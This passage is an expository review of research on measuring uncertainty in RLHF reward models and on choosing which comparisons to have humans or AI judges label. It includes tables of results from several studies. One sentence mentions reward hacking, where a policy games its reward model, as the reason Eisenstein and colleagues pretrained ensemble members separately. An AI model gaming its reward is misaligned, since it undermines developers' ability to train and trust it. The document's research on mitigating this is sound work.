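To test their rule of choosing pairs by variance, Christiano and colleagues trained the same systems on randomly chosen pairs, using simulated answers (700 for each robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game). Choosing by variance made the results worse in some tasks, but by Gleave and Irving's count it helped in about three quarters of all the tasks. Christiano and colleagues called the rule a crude approximation and thought it would be better to estimate how useful each answer would be.

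### Missing data and divided opinion

A person's choice can be hard to predict because the reward models lack data (*epistemic uncertainty*) or because people themselves differ (*aleatoric uncertainty*). More ratings can reduce only the epistemic uncertainty.

*RewardUQ* gives the standard formula for separating the two. If each member gives reply 1 a probability p of winning, then

total variance = variance of p across members + average of p × (1 − p)

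The variance across members measures the lack of data, and the average of p × (1 − p) measures how much disagreement among people the members predict. In both rows of the table, the ensemble's average prediction is 50 per cent.

| Predictions of four members | Lack of data | Divided opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

If every member of the ensemble predicts 0.5 for a pair, another answer will probably just confirm that people are split. If half predict 0.9 and half predict 0.1, an answer is evidence about which half is wrong. Asking about the second pair is much more useful, but a developer who looked only at the average prediction couldn't tell the two pairs apart, because both average 0.5.

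When people are divided on a question, the members disagree if they have little data, but with plenty of data they agree on a probability near one half. Suppose people are evenly split and each member has learned from a separate set of ten answers. The members' estimates then have a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. With 1,000 answers each, the standard deviation falls to 1.6 points, but people are as divided as before. A developer then has to decide whose preference the system should follow, or let it adapt to each user.

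### Why random questions did as well

Gleave and Irving tested these ideas on human comparisons of summaries. They built reward models from one pretrained language model with 417 million parameters, giving each member a new random last layer and its own sample of the data. At each step, the system drew 16 comparisons and chose one to learn from, until it had used 4,096.

None of three methods for choosing comparisons significantly beat choosing at random. The first chose the comparison whose predicted result was closest to 50 per cent, which tends to pick questions that divide people. The second chose by the variance across members, which should avoid this. The third chose the comparison with the highest predicted reward according to a randomly picked member.

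To find out why, they trained a model on all the human comparisons and used it in place of people. This gave them the exact probability behind every label, so they could measure each prediction's true error. The rank correlation between the members' variance and that error was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42. Even at 0.36, disagreement explained only about 13 per cent of the variation in error.

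Too few members can't be the main problem, because a variance estimated from 42 members has a relative error of only about 22 per cent by the formula that Hahami and colleagues use. Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too alike because they all came from one pretrained model, and suggest pretraining several models separately. Eisenstein and colleagues later did this to reduce reward hacking, but not to choose questions.

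The test may have understated the possible benefit, because the system could choose only from existing pairs of summaries and couldn't request more informative ones. But results from other tasks fit the explanation. Christiano and colleagues didn't build their reward models from a pretrained language model, and choosing by variance helped in most of their tasks.

A developer can also estimate uncertainty without training an ensemble. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) keep a probability distribution over a few directions in which one network's weights can vary. They update it after each answer and sample as many reward models from it as they need. In simulated control tasks, their method learned at least as much from the same number of answers as the four widely used methods they compared it with.

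### Which measure of uncertainty works best?

*RewardUQ* compares four ways of giving each reply a range of plausible scores. Two are ensembles, one of small networks on top of a frozen language model and one of LoRA adapters. The third switches off random parts of a single network on each pass. The fourth, a *Bayesian linear head*, has one set of final weights and calculates how precisely the training comparisons determine them.

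A prediction counts as confident if the ranges for the two replies don't overlap. To rank the methods, *RewardUQ* uses the score

confident and right / (right + 0.2 × wrong) − confident and wrong / (wrong + 0.2 × right)

Suppose a reward model gets 80 of 100 comparisons right, and is confident about 40 of the right ones and 5 of the wrong ones. Its score is 0.34, but if its ranges shrink to single points, it is confident every time and its score rises to 0.40. The score can therefore favour a model that never indicates uncertainty, and such a model doesn't help in choosing questions. Separately checking that predicted probabilities match actual frequencies limits this problem but doesn't remove it.

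*RewardUQ* found that no method was best in every setting, and that the choice and size of the starting model mattered most. Both the Bayesian head and the ensemble of small networks did much better on a model already trained to score replies than on a general language model. The Bayesian head scored highest in most settings, though the ensemble beat it after training on UltraFeedback, a widely used data set. An ensemble may therefore not be necessary for measuring uncertainty. But the paper tested the ranges only on existing comparisons, and did not use them to choose questions or train a policy.

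### The most uncertain pair may not be the most useful

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) did train on the chosen comparisons. For each prompt, 30 language models wrote replies. The researchers used an ensemble of small networks on one frozen model to estimate the quality of each reply and choose two for an AI judge to assess. They then trained a policy and a reward model on the results. The table shows how much each improved on its tests, where a perfect score is 1.

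| Replies chosen for training | Replies judged per prompt | Gain for policy | Gain for reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two at random | 2 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| The most uncertain pair | 2 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| The pair with the largest plausible gap in quality | 2 | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| The best and worst of all 30 | 30 | 0.111 | 0.318 |

Choosing the most uncertain pair produced a worse policy than choosing at random, and the reward model's small gain could not be distinguished from noise. Choosing two replies that could plausibly differ a lot in quality worked much better. Melikidze and colleagues think such pairs give a clearer signal than two replies of similar quality. With these pairs, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons produced a better policy than 60,000 random ones.

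Judging all 30 replies is close to rating every member separately, yet it did no better than judging two well-chosen ones. The other 28 judgements might still be useful to an ensemble, because each member could learn from the rating of its own reply. This experiment trained a single policy and used those judgements only to find the best and worst replies.

Other recent results are mixed. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, chose prompts on which the policy was uncertain, then pairs of replies that it rated very differently. With policies of up to 7 billion parameters, this method had almost no advantage over random pairs and took about 20 times as long per cycle. It did prevent the collapse in general abilities that one weak model, Gemma 2B, suffered in some of the runs with random pairs.

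*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger benefit. Its system used fewer than 20,000 labels to match ordinary training on 200,000. The system chose questions using a model of its uncertainty about the reward, but it also kept updating the policy and reward model as answers arrived, and added a small positive amount to every training signal. The tenfold reduction in labels is a result for the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the choice of questions contributed.

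### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge

Uncertainty can also determine who judges. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a plan from Google DeepMind, proposes that an AI judge that is cheap to run should ask for further guidance when it is unsure, but warns that language models do not reliably report their own uncertainty.

*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of this. Its reward model takes both replies as input and predicts the difference in quality, which avoids the arbitrary constants that can make an ensemble's members appear to disagree. The model also measures how far the pair is from its training data. If the distance exceeds a threshold, a much larger model, DeepSeek-R1, judges the pair instead.

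Xu and colleagues leave out uncertainty that comes from divided opinion, because a stronger judge can't settle a question people disagree on. For comparison, they sent the judge the same number of randomly chosen pairs. The table shows the percentage of correct choices on two tests of reward models.

| Test | Share sent to judge | None sent | Random pairs sent | Uncertain pairs sent | All sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
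| RewardBench | 24% | 87.3 | 88.2 | 90.6 | 92.3 |
| RM-Bench | 27% | 68.0 | 73.5 | 76.6 | 88.1 |

On RewardBench, sending about a quarter of the pairs to the judge gave two thirds of the benefit of sending them all. The judge took longer on the uncertain pairs than on random ones, so the total time fell by a smaller proportion than the number of calls.

The benefit for policy training was smaller. On Arena-Hard, a test of difficult user requests, a policy trained with the reward model alone won 28.1 per cent of comparisons. Sending about 18 per cent of pairs to the judge raised this to 29.8 per cent when the pairs were chosen for their uncertainty and to 28.5 per cent when they were chosen at random. On MT-Bench, the two methods had the same best result.

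These experiments used a single reward model. An ensemble could supply the uncertainty instead, but only if its members' disagreement reflected their errors better than it did in Gleave and Irving's test. Xu and colleagues also suggest sending uncertain pairs to people, which would add human judgements of the kinds of reply the policy now writes. Even when they used the judge least in policy training, they sent it 7,668 pairs. At a dollar or more per comparison, human judgements of that many pairs would cost at least $7,668, and training would have to wait for them.
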